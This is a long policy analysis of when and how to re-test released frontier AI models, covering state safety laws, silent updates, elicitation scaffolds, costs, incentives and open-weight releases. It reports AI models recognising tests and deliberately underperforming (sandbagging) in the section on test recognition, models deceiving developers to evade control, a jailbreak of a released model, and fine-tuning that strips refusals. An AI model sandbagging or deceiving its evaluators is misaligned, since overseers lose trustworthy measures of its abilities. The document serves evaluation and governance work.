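A higher test score does not count as a critical safety incident. With one exception, an incident requires actual harm, such as a death after the developer loses control of a model, or harm from a "catastrophic risk", a term the laws limit to events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer outside a test to evade control, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an intruder used the September scaffold to cause $10 million in damage without hurting anyone, the developer would normally have nothing to report.

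Another provision might apply in some cases. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model, normally every three months. If a developer's staff adopted the scaffold and the company assessed the risk, the state would receive a summary. The provision does not cover customers' use of the model.

The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The January report was accurate when the developer published it. But if the developer learned of the score of 61 and then assured customers in October that the model was below the threshold, it could be breaking the law. The laws don't expressly require the developer to correct the old report, so saying nothing is probably legally safer than offering reassurance.

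### Promises in the developer's framework

Since a large developer must comply with its own framework, it can create a re-testing duty that the legislature did not write. Suppose its framework contains this sentence:

> We will repeat our main evaluations of every model on sale each January and July, using the best publicly available scaffolds.

If the developer skipped the January re-test, California's attorney general could seek a penalty for breach of the framework, even though SB 53 does not mention scaffolds. The same would be true in New York from 2027 and, it appears, in Illinois once the framework duty begins there in 2028. The developer would have chosen the deadline itself. A voluntary policy, such as Microsoft's promise to re-evaluate its models every six months, becomes enforceable in this way only if the company includes it in the framework it publishes under these laws.

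This approach lets each developer design re-tests that suit its models, but it also gives developers a reason to promise little. A company that writes "we will revisit our assessments when appropriate" takes on less legal risk than one that names dates and methods. A company can also withdraw a promise without a regulator's approval, although it must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. The penalties are also small. California's maximum for one violation is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large developer.

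Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, which makes broken promises easier to discover. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the audit as the most significant difference from the other two states. The auditor must have access to technical expertise in frontier model safety, and the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The auditor receives unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties on frameworks and transparency reports. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

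An auditor could find that the developer had skipped the promised January re-test. But the Act does not require the auditor to test any model, and an auditor would have no clear grounds to object to a framework that never promised re-tests. If the developer missed a re-test just after an audit, the lapse might not be found until the next audit, almost a year later.

New York could go further without a new statute. The RAISE Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and allows it to consider additional reporting and publication requirements. The office could plausibly require developers to report when they learn that a released model exceeds one of their own thresholds under a new method. It is less certain that the office could require them to run tests, because the provision refers to information rather than testing.

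### Changes that outsiders cannot see

A trigger based on modification also depends on someone noticing that the developer has modified the model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines whether outsiders can find out. It defines a silent update as a change to a deployed system that materially affects its behaviour and that the provider does not disclose. The change may be to the model's weights or to the hidden instructions, safety filters, tools or running budget around them.

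The study, released in August 2026, covered nine companies that offer their own models through an API, the interface through which other software uses a model. It also covered seven hosts that serve other companies' models. One researcher scored the nine companies on 29 questions, using public documents, archived web pages and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores. The average score was 16.4 out of 37, with a range from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

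| What the company provides | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documentation of how to select a fixed version | 5 |
| A list of the versions that its general model names currently stand for | 2 |
| Release notes that flag changes relevant to safety | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact version tested | 1 |
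| A way for outsiders to confirm that the model on offer is the one evaluated | 0 |

Anthropic was the only company that named the exact version, and it met this criterion only in part. Some of its reported results were the highest scores from several internal versions, so not all of them came from the model that customers use.

A model can change while its name stays the same. Over nineteen months, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for a succession of models across ten releases. DeepSeek documented these changes publicly, so they were not silent updates in the paper's sense.

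The study measured only what companies disclose, so it cannot show how many undisclosed changes they made. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and they stress that a low score does not imply misconduct. The scores also depend on one person's judgment, though the co-author's check reduces the risk of obvious errors.

The findings still show a practical weakness in the state laws. The developer decides whether a change is substantial, and if it decides that one isn't, outsiders may never learn that there was a decision to dispute. An outsider who gets a score of 61 in September would also have to re-run the old scaffold to check whether an unannounced change to the service contributed to the higher score.

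Contracts can discourage such checks. Six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking. In most cases, the restriction is a broad term against building competing products, which could plausibly cover benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall recommend legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance.

Replicate, one of the seven hosts, labels each deployment with a code computed from its contents, so an evaluator can later check that the hosted model is identical to the one tested. A law could require every hosted model to carry a similar label and every safety report to cite it.

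Abraham and Bucknall also propose replacing terms such as "material change" with three more precise triggers:

- A marked change in capability or in how often the model refuses requests would require a full re-evaluation.
- A measurable drift in behaviour would require the provider to update its documentation.
- A change to a component, such as the tools or the running budget, would require a disclosure within a fixed period.

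The researchers offer their numerical limits only as illustrations and warn that providers might tune their systems to the chosen tests. These triggers would cover many developer changes that the state laws leave to the developer's judgment. They would not clearly cover the September scaffold, because all three begin with a change to the deployed system. To cover later gains, a drafter would need to extend the first trigger to capability increases from anyone's publicly available methods.

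### California's auditing laws and federal guidance

In September 2026 California added two laws on outside scrutiny of AI. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess whether AI systems and models comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. Before SB 813 passed, an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described these organisations as able to judge whether a model exceeds the minimum requirements. In its announcement, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, presents SB 813 as a framework for third-party assessments of safety risks.

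None of these accounts mentions a duty to re-test a released model when methods improve. Summaries can omit such details, so confirming that neither statute contains one would require checking both texts. Either way, the laws could make re-tests easier to arrange by increasing the supply of qualified evaluators.

In March 2026, Cooley described the states as acting in the absence of federal legislation on frontier models. That month, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which calls it "necessary" to follow tests before release with repeated testing afterwards. The report draws on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers.

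The report is not binding. It records gaps and disagreements among practitioners and lists the best frequency of monitoring as an open question. Rao and colleagues' main reasons for repeated testing are that controlled tests cannot reproduce real use and that a model can respond differently to the same input. Neither reason depends on the invention of better methods, though a developer that tests repeatedly for other reasons could add new scaffolds with modest extra effort.

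A future NIST standard on re-testing could have more influence, because all three state laws require a large developer's framework to describe how it incorporates national standards. A developer that committed to such a standard in its framework would have to follow it.

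## Running a re-test and acting on the result

A re-test follows much the same steps whether a scheduled date, a new method or a company's own promise triggers it. The table gives an order for these steps when the model is hosted, with one fault to look for at each.

| Step | What can go wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Screen new methods on a small, cheap set of tasks | Solutions to the tasks have leaked | The model succeeds in very few steps, or only on published tasks |
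| 2. Select the released models nearest a threshold and most widely used | The version from the first test is no longer on offer | The old method no longer gives the old score |
| 3. Fix the attacker's assumed skill and budget | The tester picks a budget that gives a convenient result | The limit has no written reason, or dates from after the first runs |
| 4. Run the old and the new method | The new scaffold suits only one developer's models | Many malformed commands and tool errors |
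| 5. Plot success against compute, and stop when the curve flattens or the budget runs out | A limit on turns or time looks like a ceiling | Failed attempts end with most of their tokens unspent |
| 6. Have an outsider check | The outsider has too little access or time | The outsider can comment on the report but cannot repeat the runs |

At any step, the model may also recognise the test and behave differently because of it.

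### Screening methods and choosing models

Researchers publish far more scaffolds and prompting methods than anyone could test in full. Testers might screen each promising one on 15 tasks, with three attempts per task and up to 10 million tokens per attempt. At $2 per million tokens, this costs at most $900 per method. The best tasks for screening are those the model already solves some of the time, because no method can raise a score that is already 100%.

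With 45 attempts, a rise from 30% to 50% is only about twice the standard error, so a screen this small can find only large gains. Testers should pass a method on to the full test even when the evidence is weak, because a false alarm costs some money but a missed method could leave a dangerous model on sale. They should run one or two tasks with the full token budget, in case the method helps only in long runs.

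An unchanged model can't have learned solutions to the test tasks that appeared after its training, but they can still leak into a re-test. The model may find them with a search tool, or they may be in the new scaffold's instructions or the examples used for fine-tuning. Testers can check the logs for visits to pages with solutions, and they can keep some tasks private. If the new method helps on the public tasks but not on the private ones, a leak is the likely cause.

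The first models to re-test are those whose last score, plus the buffer, comes closest to the threshold. Among models at a similar distance, the most widely used should come first. Models that reason at length before answering also deserve priority, because *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that enhancements can add more to them, often just by using more inference compute. One model that seems safely below the threshold is also worth including, to check the assumption that such models gain little.

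If the old method gives a clearly different score from last time, the tester may be running a different version under the same name. If the developer has withdrawn the old version from every customer, the re-test should cover its replacement instead.

### Setting the attacker's skill and budget

The AI Security Institute's protocol separates attackers by how well they can apply elicitation methods, how much they know about the subject, and how much computation they can pay for. A tester could use these distinctions to write two profiles, such as an amateur who downloads a public scaffold and spends $100, and a criminal group that has an engineer for a month and $10,000 for tokens. The lower part of the success curve would then apply to the amateur and the upper part to the group.

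Recent prices suggest that these budgets need not be large. UK AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, as its hardest hacking test. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 in tokens and its fastest about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not simply have done the same. But a profile that assumed only a government could pay for such an attack would have been wrong.

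Testers should write down the profiles and the threshold before the first run. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, recommends fixing measurable criteria before collecting data so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results.

### Running the old and the new method

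The tester runs the old and new methods on the same dated version of the model, with the same tasks and budgets. A new scaffold often relies on behavior specific to the model its developers used, such as a particular way of writing commands. On another company's model, it may fail for reasons unrelated to the model's ability, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the method adds nothing.

An attacker would repair such faults, so the tester should too. The institute's protocol includes finding and fixing egregious failures. A rule could require a fixed amount of repair work, such as five working days per model, so that a developer can't stop after an hour. The tester should report the score before and after the repairs.

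Faults in the test environment can also inflate a score. In Zero Energy, an error in the router's settings let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Testers therefore need to read the logs of successful attempts as well as failed ones.

The Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 AI Safety Index, a review released in December 2025, shows how much of this work eight companies described in their published safety documents:

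- For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests, and prompts that it rewrote after studying failures. It also used "helpful-only" versions, which rarely refuse requests, in its tests on weapons.
- For GPT-5, OpenAI reported up to 12 attempts at each security exercise. It also used helpful-only versions, scaffolds and special prompts, but did not specify which tests used which.
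- For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind reported between 10 and 50 attempts in cybersecurity tests. In tests of machine-learning research it compared 43 runs of 45 minutes with 16 runs of two hours, which both come to about 32 hours.
- For the latest models of Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, the review found no mention of elicitation methods.

The three companies that reported their methods already have most of the tools for a re-test. But the review covers tests of new models, so it doesn't show that any of these companies re-tests old ones. A company may also do more testing than it publishes.

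Gaps in the record make a later comparison harder. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a proposed reporting standard, and found that each included useful details missing from the others. A tester repeating an old method needs all of these details, including the exact prompts, limits and scoring rules.

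### Deciding when to stop

McFadyen and colleagues treated a success curve as flat when it was rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. They calculated this rate from the last doubling of the budget, where S(t) is the percentage of attempts that have succeeded within t tokens:

g = [S(t) − S(t/2)] / log₁₀ 2.

Suppose the invented model succeeds in 59% of attempts by 25 million tokens and 61% by 50 million. Then g is 2 divided by 0.301, or about 6.6, and the curve is still rising.

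On a small task set, a single lucky attempt could decide whether the curve counts as flat under this rule. With 71 tasks and five attempts at each, a rise of one point per tenfold increase amounts to about one extra success among 355 attempts in the last doubling. Testers can reduce this problem by counting a task as solved only when at least two separate attempts succeed, as McFadyen and colleagues did in another part of their study.

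A curve may also flatten because the software stopped the model. Evaluators commonly limit models to 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro and about 3.3 hours on TerminalBench. When a model reaches such a limit, its curve flattens even if it was still making progress. The simplest check is to record why each attempt ended. In the runs without feedback, about a third of the attempts on TerminalBench used up their token budget. On the other four benchmarks, at least 92% ended because the model kept giving the same answer, which suggests that more tokens would have added little with that scaffold.

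In cybersecurity, the assumed budget will often run out before the curve flattens, since all ten models in the study were still improving at 50 million tokens. Testers should then report the result as "at least 61% at this budget". If the score is just below the threshold and still rising when the budget runs out, it would be unwise to treat the model as safe on that basis.

### Models that recognise the test

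A model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly on it, which testers call sandbagging. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic warns in its 2026 Risk Report that models could sandbag dangerous-capability tests, either on human instructions or by their own choice. One possible motive is to improve their chances of release.

Models often recognize that they are being tested. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study of six OpenAI models in a test of whether they respect warnings. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being in a test in 57% to 84% of test cases, compared with 5% to 24% of similar cases from real use. But they did worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 points. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed what the test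 measured, and 23% of the time when they thought it measured something else.

This test measured behaviour rather than ability, and the researchers matched test cases to real ones only roughly. Still, a tester can't assume that recognising a test always shifts a model's score in the same direction. Signs of a problem include remarks about testing in the model's reasoning, and a much lower score on dangerous tasks than on harmless ones that need the same skills.

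More realistic tests help up to a point. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), researchers asked models to tell records of simulated work from records of real use. On ordinary tasks, the best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But scenarios that gave a model a chance to commit sabotage still looked more test-like than real use.

OpenAI finds that each generation of models is better at spotting tests, so an environment that seems realistic to one may look artificial to the next. Re-tests have an advantage because an unchanged older model doesn't get better at spotting them between tests, although a new scaffold could give it more time to notice inconsistencies.

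### The outside check

An outsider should be able to repeat some of the runs, read the logs and add tasks that the developer has not seen. Charnock and colleagues (2026) find that outside evaluators often have little time, limited access to the model and limited information about it. Improving these conditions can reduce false negatives, in which a test misses a real ability. If a rule requires only an "independent review", the reviewer could be given just the developer's own report.

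Evaluators re-testing a model benefit most from access to the exact old version without its safeguards, and to the original scaffold. Two weeks might be enough to repeat a sample of the original tests, but probably not to adapt a new scaffold. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls outside evaluators "crucial" to trusted use of advanced AI. The network's ten members include the EU, the UK and the US, so its guidance could give regulators in several places a common starting point.

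### What a year of re-tests costs

The cybersecurity exercises in the study by McFadyen and colleagues provide a basis for an estimate. There were 71 tasks and five attempts at each, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt:

71 × 5 × 50 million = 17.75 billion tokens.

At an illustrative $2 per million tokens, re-testing one model with one method would cost $35,500. Doing this for four models twice a year would cost $284,000.

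The price is realistic, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in the Zero Energy test used 73.1 million tokens for $168, or about $2.30 per million. At that price, the yearly total would be about $327,000. Also running the old method at the full budget would double the cost, but attempts can stop early if they succeed. If half succeeded after an average of 10 million tokens, testing one model with one method would cost $21,300 instead of $35,500.

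These sums leave out most of the cost, which is the staff time needed to build the tasks, adapt the scaffolds and read the logs. The AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, while the tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attempts cost roughly $2,000. Three specialists at an illustrative $200,000 a year each would cost about twice as much as the $284,000 for tokens. Tasks also need replacing once models can solve them, sometimes sooner than expected. The institute had expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy.

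Human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous, cost even more. The study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks had 527 non-expert participants, and 67 experts graded the participants' plans. At an illustrative $500 per participant and $2,000 per expert, one round would cost almost $400,000. A regulator could reserve such trials for models whose automated re-test results put them close to a threshold.

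### When a hosted model crosses a threshold

Suppose the quick test in September suggests that the invented model is now above 60. The developer should first tell the regulator and any cloud companies that also offer the model. It may also need to warn other developers, since the same scaffold could work on their models. A public announcement can wait until the first limits are in place, because attackers would learn from it which scaffold to combine with which model.

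The urgency depends on the method. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes four questions for judging a jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards. They are how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. The same questions suit a new scaffold. One that anyone can download and run with a single command would raise serious concern on the last two.

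The developer then has several ways to reduce the risk:

| Response | Likely speed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Limit tools or running budgets | Hours or days | Stops long legitimate jobs, and an attacker may divide the work among several accounts |
| Restrict the model to vetted customers | Days if a list exists, weeks if not | Shuts out smaller users who have done nothing wrong |
| Add or strengthen filters | About two weeks in one case | Blocks harmless requests |
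| Withdraw the model | The same day | Cuts off every user |

The speeds in the first two rows are estimates. The other two come from Anthropic's Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way around its safeguards that got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards.

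Over about the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. On 26 June, the government approved restoring Mythos 5 to some US organisations that had already been vetted, and they regained access before Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal.

The new filter also stopped more harmless coding requests. A developer can correct this later because it controls the filters. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports an update that passes about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model, though this is the company's own figure. For the next version, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a biology access programme developed with the US government. A developer can therefore reasonably start with broad limits and narrow them as evidence comes in.

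Fable 5 sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. A developer that copies this design after a re-test should also re-test the weaker model with the new scaffold, because the scaffold may bring that model closer to the threshold too.

Filters may also be less effective against a scaffold than against a single prompt, because a scaffold can divide an attack into small steps that each look harmless. So the developer needs two tests, one with safeguards off to measure what the model can do, and one with them on to see what an attacker could get. In the weapons study, developers added safeguards after the model met or approached some thresholds, then repeated the same test to confirm that it no longer exceeded them. They did this before release, but the sequence would be the same for a model already released.

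A developer can set interim limits before the full result is known. When OpenAI thought in August 2026 that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, it restricted network and tool access and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. For a released model, a developer could similarly limit the tools and session lengths that the new scaffold needs while the full test continues.

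### Has a re-test ever raised a released model's classification?

No developer appears to have publicly raised a released model's risk classification because a later re-test found greater capability. The closest case is Fable 5, whose safeguards were strengthened after release, but this was because of a technique for getting around its filters. Anthropic found that every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration code, and concluded that the technique had exposed no special ability.

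That comparison with weaker models is useful, but it can mislead once a later method improves the models' performance. If a new scaffold lifts ten models above a threshold, a model is not safe just because the other nine can do the same thing.

Other cases are partial examples. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company placed Astra at its Critical level after more tests, but before release. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections as a precaution and kept testing it afterwards. It could have relaxed those protections if the tests had shown that the model was below the threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for risks such as models tampering with an organisation's systems from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), but it did so because of security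 incidents.

The absence of a case is weak evidence that later gains are harmless. Developers may re-test old models rarely, with old methods, or without publishing the results. By the time a better method appears, most users may also have moved to newer models with stronger safeguards. The Zero Energy results give some evidence that old models can stay well behind, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt while its successors succeeded. But the institute compared models rather than old and new methods, so the result does not show how much GPT-5.6 Sol might gain from a better scaffold.

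### The incentive not to look

A developer that re-tests an old model may find that it has to restrict a product that is earning money. If it doesn't re-test, it can truthfully say that it knows of no problem. Several rules strengthen this incentive not to re-test, because their deadlines begin when the developer becomes aware of a change.

In an invented example, a full comparison of two methods on one model costs $71,000. The developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has crossed a threshold, in which case it expects the extra safeguards to cost $5 million. The expected cost of re-testing is then $571,000. Only an eighth of that is the test, so a subsidy for testing would hardly change the decision. A penalty of $1 million, California's maximum for one violation, would make re-testing cheaper than not re-testing only if the chance of detection were above 57%. This calculation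 leaves out the damage to the company if its model helps in a serious attack, and that risk gives a careful developer a strong reason to re-test.

The incentive can also lead a developer to keep re-testing with its old scaffold, or to avoid committing to firm dates. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the company's 2024 policy, criticized Anthropic for promising only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due, when it could have promised one at least every six months. The people who decide what to do about a bad result also usually work for the company. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders can recommend more tests or stronger protections, but the company's leadership makes the final decision.

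A fixed duty to test with current methods means developers can't benefit from not knowing what their models can do. Outside testers help further, because they don't lose sales when they find a problem. KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns* quotes Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge, who told the BBC that independent tests are "critical" because companies can't be relied on alone. But testing by the AI Security Institute is voluntary, so a developer that fears the result could refuse access. Outside testing works better if the regulator picks the tester and the models, and if a levy on all large developers pays for it.

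A regulator could also reward outsiders who find ways to draw more ability out of a model after its release. Anthropic has opened a programme for security researchers to report ways around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. A similar programme for capability could accept any public method that raises a released model's score by more than a set amount, if the researcher can repeat the result.

To reduce developers' fear of punishment, a rule could promise no penalty for an earlier result that was too low if the developer reports the new one within, say, five working days and applies interim limits at once. This could excuse careless first tests, so the rule could give full protection only when the score rose because of a method invented after the first test. If the developer had ignored a scaffold that was already in wide use, the regulator could still penalise it for the original test, perhaps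 with a lower fine because it reported the error. A developer that knew of the higher score and kept it secret should get no protection.

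## Open-weight models, which cannot be recalled

When a re-test shows that a hosted model has crossed a threshold, its developer can limit tools, add filters or withdraw the model. None of these steps affects weights that people have already downloaded. If OpenAI switched off all its servers, existing copies of its open-weight gpt-oss models would still work.

### What changes when the weights are public

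Anyone who downloads a model's weights can copy them, alter them, run them on private machines and pass them on, without the developer's knowledge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) therefore describes releasing weights as irreversible.

Downloaders can also remove the safeguards. Filters are separate programs that run alongside the model, so a user can leave them out. The tendency to refuse dangerous requests is in the weights, but further training can undo it. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. RAND, a policy research organisation, recently tested several open-weight models. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads this work, calls removing the safeguards "pretty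 trivial and low-cost". *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that users can even weaken safeguards by accident while fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose.

The developer also cannot see how people use downloaded copies of the model. In September 2026 it emerged that people had used Anthropic's Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that this was discovered partly because Claude runs on a closed system that Anthropic oversees. Without such records, the developer of a downloaded model would learn of a later gain in the model's abilities only from published work, from outsiders who contact it, or from an attack.

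Hardware still limits who can run the largest models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters. The full version needs 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips, and a compressed version needs four of the newer B300 chips. Few amateurs own this hardware, but they can rent it or pay a company that hosts the model.

### A buffer for the model's whole useful life

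Because no later test of an open-weight model can lead to a recall, the period in the buffer formula becomes the whole time in which the model remains useful to someone who wants to do harm. With steady gains, the buffer grows quickly:

| Useful life | Gains of 3x a year | Gains of 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3x | 10x |
| 2 years | 9x | 100x |
| 3 years | 27x | 1,000x |

Gains probably don't continue at a steady rate, because an old model may run out of ability for new methods to bring out. Suppose the first year multiplies the model's effective compute by r, and each later year's gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, is a fraction q of the previous year's. The total gain can then never exceed

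r^(1/(1 − q)).

If r is 3 and q is one half, the model gains 3x in the first year, 1.7x in the second and 1.3x in the third, and the total never exceeds 9x. A 9x buffer would then be enough however long people used the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* proposes a similar buffer of tenfold. But if q is 0.8, the limit is 243x. The size of a permanent buffer thus depends heavily on how fast the gains fade, which nobody has measured well.

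A developer can sell a hosted model that falls inside the buffer if it adds stronger safeguards. But a determined user can remove any safeguard from an open-weight model, so for these models the buffer determines whether the developer may publish the weights at all.

### Two cases of later gains from 2025

In January 2025, two projects showed how much fine-tuning could improve models whose weights were already public. Both used models that reason at length before answering, an approach OpenAI had introduced with its o1 model in September 2024 without publishing the method.

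The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model, R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company transferred some of R1's ability to six smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. DeepSeek used R1 to generate 800,000 examples and fine-tuned the smaller models to imitate them, a technique called distillation.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to get a similar result. They collected about 59,000 questions, had a Google model write out its reasoning for each, and selected 1,000 examples for quality, difficulty and variety. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on these examples. When the model runs, their software can stop it from ending its reasoning and insert the word "Wait", which often leads the model to check its work and correct a mistake.

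The table shows results on three benchmarks. AIME 2024 contains 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, and MATH-500 contains 500 competition problems. GPQA Diamond contains 198 advanced questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

| Version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | None | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
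| s1, fine-tuning only | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1, with longer reasoning | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek's distilled version | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

s1 started from exactly the model in the first row. DeepSeek may have started from a less finished version of the same model, so the comparison with its result is approximate. DeepSeek also did not use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which it expected could raise the scores substantially.

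The s1 fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours. At an illustrative $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $20. This excludes the cost of collecting the 59,000 examples and of the experiments needed to find a good selection of them. Training on all 59,000 took 394 chip-hours and brought no substantial gain over the selection. At the same rate per example, training on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples would take about 5,300 chip-hours and cost roughly $16,000.

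The choice of examples mattered. With 1,000 picked at random, the model scored only 36.7% on AIME. Selecting good examples took skill, but the team published its data and code, so others could repeat the result without that skill.

Alibaba had released the Qwen model about four months earlier, in September 2024. A tester at that time would probably have missed most of this gain, even with a lot of computing power. When Muennighoff and colleagues ran the original model up to 64 times per question and took the most common answer, it still scored below s1. The Google model that wrote the examples did not come out until December. A newer model can therefore supply training material that makes an older one more capable.

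Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the Qwen model had already learned to reason in its original training, and that the fine-tuning only activated this ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gives the same interpretation. A DeepSeek experiment offers some support. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, without examples from a stronger model, to train a small Qwen mathematics model from August 2024, before any reasoning model was public. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own finished version.

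The size of the gain depended on the subject. A buffer of 25 points would have been too small on AIME, where s1 gained 30 points and DeepSeek's version about 46. On the other two benchmarks, a buffer of 15 points would have covered both models' gains. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AIME by 28.9% to 9.3%, but lost to it on the science questions by 33.8% to 49.9%. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models and reached the conclusion in its title. Dangerous work in biology requires a lot of specialised knowledge, so it may benefit less from longer reasoning than mathematics does, but none of these benchmarks measures dangerous abilities directly.

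Researchers soon improved on the first results. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the s1 team replaced the Google examples with ones from R1 and applied the method to Qwen models of several sizes. Many newer open-weight models, including gpt-oss, already reason this way when they are released, so a pre-release test captures most of this gain, but it gives little indication of how large the next one will be.

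### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to estimate how dangerous others could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe fine-tuning the larger of the two gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, a third area that OpenAI tracks, because they considered the model far from dangerous in it.

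The team assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and at least $1 million for computing. This attacker could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its other abilities. They then trained it on relevant biology tasks with a web browser, and separately on computer-security exercises.

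They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The main reference point was the "High" level in OpenAI's safety policy, which in biology means a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level.

- **Biology:** On OpenAI's own tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point above o3 on one test and below it on the rest. On four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.
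- **Cybersecurity:** Fine-tuning brought at most a slight improvement, within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed the task without hints.

The researchers concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not substantially advance them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and found that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either area.

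This test was much more demanding than checking how often the released version refuses. But a result below High does not show that the model had room to improve without reaching that threshold. OpenAI had treated its ChatGPT Agent product as High in biology the month before, so the threshold was within reach of its technology at the time. The study also set no numerical safety margin below the threshold.

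There seems to be little published outside criticism of the experiment. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* does present the biology results as more worrying, citing a gap of only 1.2 points between gpt-oss and a leading closed model on one test as a sign that open models were catching up. That reading is compatible with OpenAI's conclusion, because a release can add little to what is already available and still be close to a threshold.

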